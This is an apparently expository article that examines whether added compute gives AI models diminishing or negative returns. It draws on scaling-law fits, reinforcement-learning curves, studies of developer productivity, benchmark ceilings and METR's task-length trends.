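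Ganz (2022), *Goldilocks vs. Robin Hood*, proposes an alternative to the two-line test that compares three fitted models: one that can change direction any number of times, one that can't change direction, and one that changes direction exactly once. In more than 200,000 simulated datasets, built from 405 curves that either always rise or have a single peak, this method controlled false findings better than the two-line test and detected more of the real peaks. Combining the two methods did better still. With only a few dozen AI models to analyze, running both tests takes almost no time, and if they disagree, that would be a good reason not to announce a peak.

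### What confounds AI data

These tests describe how an outcome moves with an input. Whether the input caused the movement depends on where the data came from.

Newer models differ from older ones in algorithms and data as well as compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After adjusting for release period and developer, it found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into benchmark performance 41 times as effectively as models at the 10th percentile. If a model at the 90th percentile scores 50%, a model at the 10th percentile that used ten times as much compute has only about a quarter of the first model's effective compute. The paper estimates that a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer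 by about 2.2, so the second model would score about 38%. A plot of the two models' scores against raw compute would show a steep negative return, even though more compute would have improved either model.

Bias in the opposite direction can hide a real decline. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that laboratories choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, for example from small trial runs. If they give their best algorithms the most compute, the estimated effect of compute will include some of the effect of better algorithms. Comparing models of different ages has a similar effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that pooling all models, instead of comparing models within a family, tends to overstate the effect of compute on capability.

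The usual remedy, adjusting for release date, only partly works. Compute has grown over time, so the effects of compute and time are hard to separate, and some algorithms help more at larger scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments in which replacing an LSTM, an older design, with a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶, so no single adjustment for better algorithms fits both cases. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the source of those experiments, argues that much of what others had measured as algorithmic progress over time may be a result of growing compute. The published estimates of yearly software progress that Epoch AI collected have error bars running from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

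Models past the peak may also never be released. Suppose value follows the earlier quadratic 12C − C², which peaks at 36 when C = 6. A laboratory that trains models at C = 7, 8 and 9 would find them worth 35, 32 and 27, and it would probably keep selling the C = 6 model. Public data would then end at the peak and look the same as the start of a plateau. Records of unreleased training runs would be especially useful here, but outsiders rarely see them.

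Prices change at the same time as capability. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but much of the progress in top scores has come from using more expensive models. If an old model does $12 worth of work on a task for $1, and a new one does $14 worth for $5, the customer's net benefit falls from $11 to $9. Usage may then drop because of the price, even though the new model's work is worth more. To distinguish this from a fall in the value of the work, an analyst needs to record the price and the gross benefit separately, which sales data alone don't allow.

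Users also choose their models, and they may save their hardest work for the strongest one. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) shows how this can make the strongest model look worse than it is. Hua studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, from seven days in July and August 2026. The merge rate was 2.6 percentage points higher for pull requests that named Claude Opus 4.8 than for those that named Claude Fable 5, the model with the higher benchmark scores. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer significant.

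### Designs that isolate capability

Randomly assigning people to models, as Merali did in both his experiments, removes self-selection and makes the comparison between any two models fair. But his models differed in release date and training methods as well as compute, so the estimated effect of compute is still partly observational. Merali multiplied that effect by the yearly growth in compute to attribute 56% of the yearly reduction in task time to compute, and assigned the remaining 44% to better algorithms. This split is imprecise because the compute effect is uncertain.

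A trial that looks for a peak should estimate the curve separately by skill, because an average over mixed groups could look flat when one group is gaining and another is losing. In the translation experiment, Merali found gains four times larger among lower-skilled translators.

Trials also have practical problems, and Hua lists several. Developers may work differently when they know they are being studied, they often don't use the tool they were assigned, and they usually work on the researcher's tasks instead of their own.

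Families of models that differ only in scale let researchers separate the effect of size from the effects of data and design. The Pythia models are the standard example. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) used four of them, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because they share the same data, architecture and training procedure. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (2026) describes a Chinese family built for a similar question. Researchers working in English had found that larger models were worse at predicting how people read, a pattern called inverse scaling. In other languages, researchers had to rely on mixed sets of models, so they couldn't isolate the effect of size. The new family has five sizes, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all trained on the same 30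 billion tokens.

Families of models that differ only in compute are limited to small models, because training a large model several times is expensive, so they would not show a decline that begins only at the frontier. Tests on these families also measure what the models can do, not the value people get from using them. The cleanest design would train such a family and then randomly assign each person to one of its models.

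Sometimes an outside event comes close to random assignment. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users before, during and after the suspension, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. She subtracted the second group's changes from the first group's, which removes anything that affected both groups equally on a given day. With Fable 5 available, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

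That interval is compatible with a small gain, no change or a small loss. To argue for a plateau, an analyst should name the smallest change that would matter, then show that the interval excludes anything larger. If a two-point change matters, Hua's estimate rules out a loss of that size but not a gain. The outcome also had little room to rise, since developers were already merging more than 90% of their pull requests. In a sample of 2,019, developers did 95% of the merging on their own pull requests, so a merge mostly shows that the developer thought the work was done.

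Hua also studied five ordinary model upgrades. Within the same developer and project, the merge rate fell by 1.2 points after the switch, with an interval from −2.3 to −0.02. This is weak evidence of negative returns, because the interval only just excludes zero, the estimate is one of many that Hua did not adjust for multiple comparisons, and Claude Code, the tool the developers were using, had a quality problem in the week after one of the releases. Developers who did not switch also had slightly lower merge rates after the new models came out.

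AI developers can test for a peak better than outsiders can by staging their releases. They could give a new model to a random tenth of users, then half, then everyone, and at each stage before the last compare those users with the ones still on the old model. The two groups should be compared over the same period because other things can change along with the model. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a design platform that switched to a newer model midway through an experiment on something else. The control group's server error rate fell from 1.303% to 0.328%, and more tasks finished within a minute. Traffic and season were also changing, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the upgrade.

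When a company has already released a new version to everyone, *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) suggests comparing people who use it for different tasks. If the upgrade mostly improved coding, people who already used the system for code should gain more than people who used it for fiction. On synthetic data, where the true effect was known, the method recovered 81% to 88% of it, and all of it after correcting for measurement error. On real data, coders and fiction writers would also need to have followed similar trends without the upgrade, which is a strong assumption.

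Follow-up should last months at least. Users may need time to learn a new model, so their results could drop and then recover even if capability hasn't changed, which would look like a real decline. Losses such as fading skills may also take longer to appear than gains in speed. Hua's comparison covered the week before and the week after each upgrade, which is long enough to detect a sudden change but not a slow one.

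The table below lists the observations that would favour each shape, given data of this quality. "Value" means gross value, minus any harm to outsiders if the question is about society.

| Shape | Value just past the supposed top | When compute gets cheaper | At much higher capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| True peak | Falls, with a slope interval entirely below zero | The best level of capability stays about where it was | Stays below its earlier high |
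| Plateau | Changes by less than the smallest amount that matters, with an interval narrow enough to show it | Value stays level, and reaching that level costs less | Stays level |
| Peak caused by cost alone | Still rises, while value minus cost falls | The best level of capability moves up | Keeps rising, though each gain may cost more than it is worth |
| Dip | Falls, as with a true peak | The range where value falls stays about where it was | Rises again, with a clearly positive slope beyond the low point |

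## What scaling-law fits show about added compute

Of the four claims about negative returns, the claim that adding compute makes models less capable is the easiest to check, because researchers have trained hundreds of models largely to measure its effect. A scaling law is the equation they fit to the results. It usually predicts a model's loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower loss is better, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

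### The loss equation

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is irreducible loss: text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal model would have some. The second term is the loss from having a model of limited size, and the third is the loss from training it on limited data. These two terms together are the reducible loss.

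Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, and got different constants:

| Constant | Original fit | Re-estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
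| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The original fitting program averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them. The averages were so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit, as the original team later confirmed. The program also produced confidence intervals so narrow that, by the replicators' calculation, they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Both sets of constants are now mainly of historical interest, since they describe the data and model designs of 2022. The shape of the curve matters more for whether there is a peak.

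### What a tenfold increase buys

Training takes about C = 6ND operations. To find the best way to spend a fixed C, substitute D = C/(6N) into the equation and set the slope with respect to N to zero. The result is

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The two reducible terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio as compute grows, and both shrink in proportion to C^(−p), where p = αβ/(α + β). With the original constants, p is about 0.155, so ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.155), or 0.70, which removes 30% of the remaining reducible loss. With the re-estimated constants, p is 0.178 and the same increase in compute removes 34%.

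| Compute (operations) | Reducible loss, original fit | Removed by the last tenfold increase | Total loss, original fit | Total loss, re-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.860 | | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 10²¹ | 0.602 | 0.258 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 10²² | 0.421 | 0.181 | 2.11 | 2.14 |
| 10²³ | 0.295 | 0.126 | 1.99 | 2.03 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.207 | 0.088 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.145 | 0.062 | 1.84 | 1.91 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.101 | 0.043 | 1.79 | 1.88 |

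If the reducible loss is KC^(−p), one more operation lowers it by pKC^(−p−1). This marginal gain shrinks about 14-fold each time compute grows tenfold, but it stays positive at every C. Returns therefore diminish, and the total loss approaches a plateau at E.

The last two columns show the risk of extrapolating. The two fits nearly agree between about 10¹⁹ and 10²² operations, the range that covers most of the original runs. At 10²⁶, the original constants predict a loss of 1.79, which no amount of compute could reach under the re-estimated constants. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the equation itself also extrapolates poorly. The equation describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but when it is fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones get worse as the gap in compute widens.

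Other calculations suggest much lower returns. In January 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute under the scaling law OpenAI published in 2020, because loss falls only as the 0.05 power of compute. Lu's *The Race to Efficiency* (2025) uses nearly the same exponent and finds that cutting the loss from 1.0 to 0.68 would take about 3,000 times the compute, or 3,000 years on the original machines. With Hoffmann's original constants, halving the reducible loss takes only 88 times the compute.

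Much of the difference arises because Ord and Lu halve total loss, using a formula with no irreducible term, so in principle enough compute would drive the loss to zero. If text has an irreducible loss, E, no amount of compute can bring total loss below it. Lu's target of 0.68 is well below both estimates of E in the table, but the comparison is loose because E depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens. None of these calculations gives a negative return. Lu concludes that better efficiency can offset the diminishing returns. In his equation, loss reaches the target in about 20 years if efficiency doubles every two years, and in about six years if it doubles every six months.

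### What the equation could never show

The fitting procedure works with the logarithms of A and B, which forces both to be positive. Loss then falls with model size everywhere if α is positive and rises everywhere if α is negative, and the same holds for β and data. No choice of constants lets loss fall with size up to some point and then rise. The absence of a peak is therefore partly an assumption, although the 30% is a measurement.

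A poor fit could still have contradicted the assumption, but the replication's errors mostly cluster tightly around zero. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs, all with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. Some of the losses in that group were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain losses that high, though the models were far too large for the amount of data they were trained on.

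For a fixed amount of compute, there is an optimal model size. Hoffmann's team held compute fixed, varied the size of the model, and found that loss fell and then rose, a pattern they fitted with a parabola. Beyond the optimum, a bigger model does worse because it leaves less compute for data. Their 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, but was a quarter of the size and trained on about four times the data. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, the forerunner of MMLU-Pro, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Gopher's lower score reflects a misallocated compute budget, with too little training data for the model's size, rather than a negative return to scale.

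A developer can avoid the region where loss rises again by increasing parameters and training tokens together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the optimal number of tokens per parameter is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), which hardly changes with compute because α and β are nearly equal. The re-estimated constants give a ratio of about 20, the same as Chinchilla used, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

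### Attainable scores and compute

Loss on text is only a stand-in for what people want from a model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, look at test scores instead. They gathered results for about 5,000 existing models and evaluated some 2,400 more, all with open weights, on six benchmarks. Most of these are "post-trained" versions of a smaller number of base models, trained further to follow instructions or solve problems. For each level of pre-training compute, the paper estimates the score that only the top 2% of models exceed and treats it as the score a competent developer could attain.

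The fitted curve is

q(z) = y₀ + H/(1 + e^(−(a + bz))),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute and y₀, H, a and b are constants. At 10²⁴ operations it gives attainable scores of 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 70% on BBH (assorted reasoning), 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on both MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) and MuSR (reasoning about stories), and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science).

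Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curve stayed accurate over time by fitting it to models from one period and checking it against models from the next, across four periods ending in March 2025. If the curve is still accurate, 98% of the new models should score at or below it. The actual share was within two percentage points of that on four of the six benchmarks. The main exception was MATH Level 5, where later models kept scoring above the curve. Among models released after the leaderboard closed, the improvement in mathematics came mostly from high-compute models, the opposite of what would happen if performance peaked at some level of compute and then fell.

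But Zhang and colleagues don't allow b to be negative, so their curve can't fall, and its good fit doesn't rule out a peak. The paper's comparison with three other curves is more useful because one of them, a step function, gives each range of compute its own constant score and so can fall.

| Curve | Can it fall? | Error on the fitted period | Error on the next period | Average miss in coverage, next period |
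|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constant for all models | No | 5.35 | 6.23 | 3.6 points |
| Steps | Yes | 4.01 | 5.00 | 2.8 points |
| Flexible rising curve | No | 4.00 | 4.92 | 2.4 points |
| Sigmoid | No | 4.08 | 4.93 | 2.2 points |

(The errors are in thousandths, on a measure that penalises a curve much more for being below the best models than for being above the weaker ones.) Allowing the curve to fall gave no advantage. The steps, which can fall, fitted slightly better than the sigmoid in the original period, but so did the flexible curve that can only rise, and both rising curves predicted the next period better than the steps did. This is evidence against a large decline within the range of the data. It is weaker evidence about the top of that range, because these figures average over six benchmarks and all levels of compute, and a decline confined to the few largest models would barely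 change them.

Zhang and colleagues also found that base models, before post-training, often break the pattern, with a model that used more compute scoring lower than one that used less. Those comparisons span families that differ in data and design, so the confounding described in the previous section affects them too. The upper edge of the post-trained scores rises much more consistently with compute. The raw scores of some large base models may therefore have understated what the models could do.

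Zhang and colleagues found slight evidence to the contrary. They reduced the benchmark scores to three underlying factors, which together explain about 95% of the variation, and only the first clearly rose with compute. Added compute seems to improve one broad kind of ability, but its effect on the others is less clear.

### What residuals would count against a rising curve

Suppose the true attainable score rose to 60% and then fell to 50%, and an analyst fitted a sigmoid, which can't fall. The curve would level off between those two scores. More than 2% of models would beat it near the true peak, but almost none would far beyond the peak, where the gap between the curve and the best models would keep growing with compute. This pattern wouldn't appear if the attainable score really did level off as the sigmoid described.

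The relevant evidence is a run of errors with the same sign at the top of the compute range, preceded by errors of the opposite sign. An average error can't reveal this pattern, because errors in different ranges of compute can cancel out, and averaging their absolute sizes removes the signs. The pattern should also recur in successive periods and in unrelated model families, on benchmarks where the best models aren't already close to the maximum score.

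This takes many large models. If the curve is right, each model has a 2% chance of beating it, so the chance that none of n independent models does is 0.98^n, which drops below 5% only at n = 149. The earliest period of the leaderboard data has 52 models built on Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B or Qwen2 72B. Even if these were independent, there would be a 35% chance that none beat the curve, and models built on the same base are hardly independent. A direct test would remove the restriction on b and estimate the slope among the largest models alone, by the two-line method or something similar. Even that could miss a decline, because developers can choose not to release a larger model that turns out worse than a smaller one.

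### Reinforcement learning

The compute in these laws goes into pre-training, where a model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how the success rate R depends on RL compute C. They fitted

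R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that produces half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. (A and B are unrelated to the constants in the loss equation.) With B = 2, close to the estimate for the team's preferred recipe, twice C_mid gives 80% of the gain and ten times C_mid gives 99%. Returns quickly approach zero after that, but the curve cannot fall because B is positive.

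Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, and predicted the next 50,000. The later results were close to the prediction. With the preferred recipe, the ceiling was a success rate of about 61% on held-out mathematics problems, with an uncertainty of about two percentage points based on repeat runs.

That ceiling depends on the training recipe and the model. In one comparison, doing the final layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised it from 52% to 61%. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. Letting the model write longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so an early comparison would have favored the worse setting. An RL run may therefore level off because of something the developer can change.

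It can also be hard to tell whether a run is levelling off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both the sigmoid and a straight line in log compute to two runs on the same 14-billion-parameter model. Both curves explained more than 99% of the variance on average. When the researchers extended the runs to nearly twice the compute, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling, while the run that mixed in programming problems bent towards a plateau. They note that Meta has also reported straight-line gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model.

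A theoretical model by Cheng and colleagues can explain why both curves fit. In it, RL mostly changes how often an AI model picks a reasoning strategy that works. While that probability moves by up to 30 percentage points, each formula stays within about one point of the theoretical model's exact curve. A close fit over a short stretch is therefore almost guaranteed, and is weak evidence of what comes next. The derivation also assumes that training on one problem helps with the test problems, so it rules out a decline from the start, as the loss equation does. In their experiments, however, training lowered some scores outside the subjects it covered.

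### Ord's estimates, and compute at answer time

A model can also use more compute when it answers, by writing a longer chain of reasoning or making several attempts. In October 2025, Ord compared the effects of adding compute at answer time and adding it to RL, using OpenAI's published charts for o1 and o3. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, 100 times more compute at answer time raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On that trend, RL would need 10,000 times more compute to raise the score from 20% to 80%.

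Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 16, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by about 4 at answer time and by about 2 in RL. Both returns are positive, but multiplying the odds by a fixed factor adds fewer and fewer percentage points once the score is high.

Ord's main worry was cost. RL began as a tiny part of the training budget, so early increases added little to the total. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. He estimated that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next through RL alone would take about a million times more RL compute, and concluded that RL could not be scaled cheaply for much longer.

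The million-fold estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Ord took a rough estimate that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth a 1,000-fold increase in compute at answer time, then doubled the number of tenfold steps from three to six because RL was half as effective. If RL needed 1.5 times as many steps instead of twice as many, the estimate would fall to about 32,000-fold. The slopes come from a handful of charts, mostly from one company and one kind of exam, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the most important chart.

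Critics also objected that RL was young and that its methods would improve. The work of Khatri and colleagues supports this objection but doesn't refute Ord's estimate. The longest forecasts by Khatri and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues each covered a doubling of compute, far short of a factor of a million. Ord's estimate describes the gain from more compute with methods held roughly fixed, so it doesn't limit what better methods can do or what falling prices make affordable.

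The developer pays for answer-time compute again with every answer, unlike training compute. Ord estimated that most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from letting them write about 30 times as much. A user might pay 30 times as much for a correct proof but not for a slightly better email, so the amount of compute worth paying for to the user depends on the task, even if more compute always improves accuracy.

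If a model solves a problem with probability r on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − r)^N, which never falls as N grows. But using that success requires recognising the correct answer among the attempts, and the gains can be much smaller than the average success rate suggests. On BoxNet, a planning task, Cheng and colleagues' base model solved 3.8% of problems on a single attempt. If it had the same chance on every problem, 1,024 attempts would solve practically all of them. They solved 34%, because the model had almost no chance on most of the problems. After RL, the model solved 9.9% on a single attempt and 51% with 1,024.

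No such theorem covers a single, longer chain of reasoning, where the model may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Ord mentions combinations of model and benchmark whose scores level off below 80%. Experiments are needed to determine whether more thinking can lower a score, since the smooth curves in these charts can't show this.

### Whether models converge

If every extra operation buys less, smaller developers might catch up. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues work this out for two developers who start with the same $1,000 training budget. One never spends more. The other, the leader, multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The reducible loss follows nearly the same formula as above, 1070C^(−0.155), and $1,000 initially buys 10²⁰ operations. Putting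 those numbers in gives:

| Year | Leader's budget | Reducible loss at $1,000 | Leader's reducible loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 1.8 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.034 | 19 |

The leader's relative advantage is greatest after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader's budget keeps growing exponentially. The leader's own model never stops improving, so if its owner regrets the spending, it will be because the advantage is no longer worth the money.

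The result depends on both developers getting the same algorithms. The 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues measured suggests developers often don't. Some algorithmic improvements also help large models more than small ones. In the paper's own data, models that are cheap to run had been catching up with the best on MMLU-Pro, but the gap looked constant or even widening when the researchers compared models by size, a rough substitute for training compute.

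Small differences in loss may matter a great deal on long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 99.9%. On a single step they are nearly indistinguishable. On a task of 100 steps that must all be right, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 90%. At 1,000 steps, the second still succeeds 37% of the time and the first almost never does.

Gundlach and colleagues found that on tasks with several steps, the leader's advantage lasts longer but still fades. However, their curve for a single step tops out at 80%, because no model in their data had scored higher on MMLU. Even a leader that reached that ceiling would fail most long tasks, which limits how much an advantage could matter. They accept that the effect would be weaker on tasks where high accuracy is possible. They also accept that tiny differences in loss can hide large differences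 in ability, for example when predicting the few tokens that involve arithmetic requires a model to have learned its rules. They add that competition between models may magnify small advantages.

The last column of the table would matter for long tasks if a model's error rate per step were proportional to its reducible loss. The length of task a model could finish half the time would then be roughly inversely proportional to that loss. The leader could handle tasks 7 times as long in year 10 and 19 times as long in year 15, even as the difference in loss shrank to almost nothing. The proportionality is only an assumption, and the calculation would not hold for a model that notices and repairs its own mistakes, because one wrong step would no longer ruin the task. Still, two people can accept the same scaling law and disagree about convergence if one cares about the difference between the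 models' errors and the other about the ratio.

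## Benchmark ceilings and trends in capability over time

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks scored from 0% to 100%, so yearly gains in the best model's score must eventually shrink, however fast models are improving. People who argue that AI progress is running out point to these shrinking gains more often than they cite a loss equation.

### Why gains shrink near the ceiling

If the best score so far is s%, future gains can't total more than 100 − s points. A record of 44% can rise by 16 points a year for three more years, but not for a fourth. If the record keeps rising indefinitely, its gains must shrink toward zero, because endless gains above any fixed size would eventually push it past 100%.

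Suppose a developer's models double their odds of a correct answer every year, starting from one right answer for every four wrong ones:

| Year | Odds of a correct answer | Score | Gain in points | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20.0% | | |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33.3% | 13.3 | 17% |
| 2 | 1 | 50.0% | 16.7 | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 66.7% | 16.7 | 33% |
| 4 | 4 | 80.0% | 13.3 | 40% |
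| 5 | 8 | 88.9% | 8.9 | 44% |
| 6 | 16 | 94.1% | 5.2 | 47% |
| 7 | 32 | 97.0% | 2.9 | 48% |

Between years 3 and 7, the annual gain in points falls by more than 80%. Over the same years the odds keep doubling, and each new model removes a larger share of its predecessor's errors. An observer could therefore describe progress as slowing, steady or accelerating, depending on which column of the table they use.

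The practical ceiling can also be lower than 100%. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 95%.

### Two arguments from late 2025

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) disputes predictions that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive rate. Part of its evidence is that annual gains on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, although yearly research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

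The 16.1 points match the distance from GPT-3's score of 43.9% to Gopher's 60.0%. By 2025 the best models scored around 90%, too close to 100% for another gain of that size. If the 3.6 points took the record from 88.7% to 92.3%, they cut the share of wrong answers by 32%, from 11.3% to 7.7%. The earlier gain cut it by 29%, from 56.1% to 40.0%, so progress didn't slow by this measure. It did slow when measured by the odds of a correct answer, which the earlier gain multiplied by 1.9 and the later one by 1.5.

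El Louadi's point about cost is better supported. Nearly five times the spending bought roughly the same proportional cut in errors, which is a diminishing return on money. It's hard to say how steeply the return diminished, because the spending figures come largely from PitchBook and CB Insights, which track investment in all kinds of AI companies, and only some of that money goes to training frontier models.

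*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* estimates that a tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two points on MMLU-Pro. The estimate comes from a sigmoid that levels off near 95% and is anchored to two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ operations and Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵. Two data points can't determine where a sigmoid levels off, so the ceiling is mostly an assumption. The paper reports that several other families of curves agree at high compute, but the ones it names all level off too. It also takes an exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann's team and applies it to compute, but in their equation it applies to model size. With that exponent, each tenfold increase in compute removes 54% of the reducible loss instead of 30%, so the curve reaches its ceiling too soon.

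On the paper's own curve, the low figure applies only to scores some way above today's best. The curve reaches 90% at 10²⁵ operations and 95% at 5.6 × 10²⁵, so less than a tenfold increase in compute adds five points and halves the number of wrong answers. Gains shrink to one or two points only later, when almost no wrong answers remain.

Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark with a ceiling of 95%, and ten times the compute closes 30% of the remaining gap, as it does for the reducible loss. The score then rises by 1.5 points, so a gain of that size is consistent with steady scaling this close to a ceiling. The paper gives a good reason to stop using MMLU-Pro to compare frontier models, but little reason to think that more compute has stopped improving capability.

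### A new test that went from 1% to 100%

The trend over the following year was very different on tests where models still had room to improve. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of interactive environments, in March 2026. At launch, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored below 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. The foundation verified the result, which Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

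GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Within eight months, one model had reached the maximum score on the adapted setup, while the standard setup still had at least 21 points left. No successor to GPT-6.2 Astra can show a gain on the adapted setup, even if it is far better.

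The rapid rise also comes partly from how benchmarks are designed. Test designers look for tasks that current models fail, so a new benchmark usually starts near its floor, where scores can rise but can barely fall. A series of new benchmarks that each start near zero and end near 100% shows that models keep learning to do things they couldn't do before, but not whether each gain in capability was larger than the last.

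### Task length: exponential or sigmoid?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that has no fixed maximum. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length t of a task. It then fits each model's probability of success as

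p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

When t = h, p is one half, so the model should complete tasks of length h half the time. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

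METR's original study in March 2025 fitted a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the data fit a plateau equally well. They took fifteen record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max from November 2025, and fitted

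h(d) = γ/(1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂))),

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. In their fit, the inflection point (the midpoint of the curve, where h is half of γ) fell on June 6, 2025.

The inflection date implies a ceiling, because the curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection. Ge and colleagues give the curve's mean squared error as 27.37, presumably in square minutes. With fifteen models, the curve can't miss any one of them by more than √(15 × 27.37), or about 20 minutes. It therefore can't have been above about 2 hours 37 minutes when GPT-5 came out, two months after the inflection, so its ceiling can't be above about 5¼ hours.

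METR rejected logistic fits because it had seen no slowdown, and because the early part of a logistic curve reveals little about where the curve will end. The proportional growth rate of the horizon h is δ₁(1 − h/γ), where γ is the ceiling. When h is at 5% of γ, growth is still at 95% of its original rate, and noise can easily hide the difference. But by the inflection point, the rate has halved. If June 2025 had been the inflection point, the doubling time should already have been about twice as long as in the early years, and still lengthening.

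Ge and colleagues also offered a second model with a later plateau:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

"Base" is what a model can do without extended reasoning, and "reasoning" is what training in step-by-step thinking adds. Each follows its own sigmoid over time. When several sigmoids are multiplied and their steep phases come one after another, the product looks roughly exponential until the last one flattens. On this view, METR's trend continues only if new breakthroughs keep arriving. The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off.

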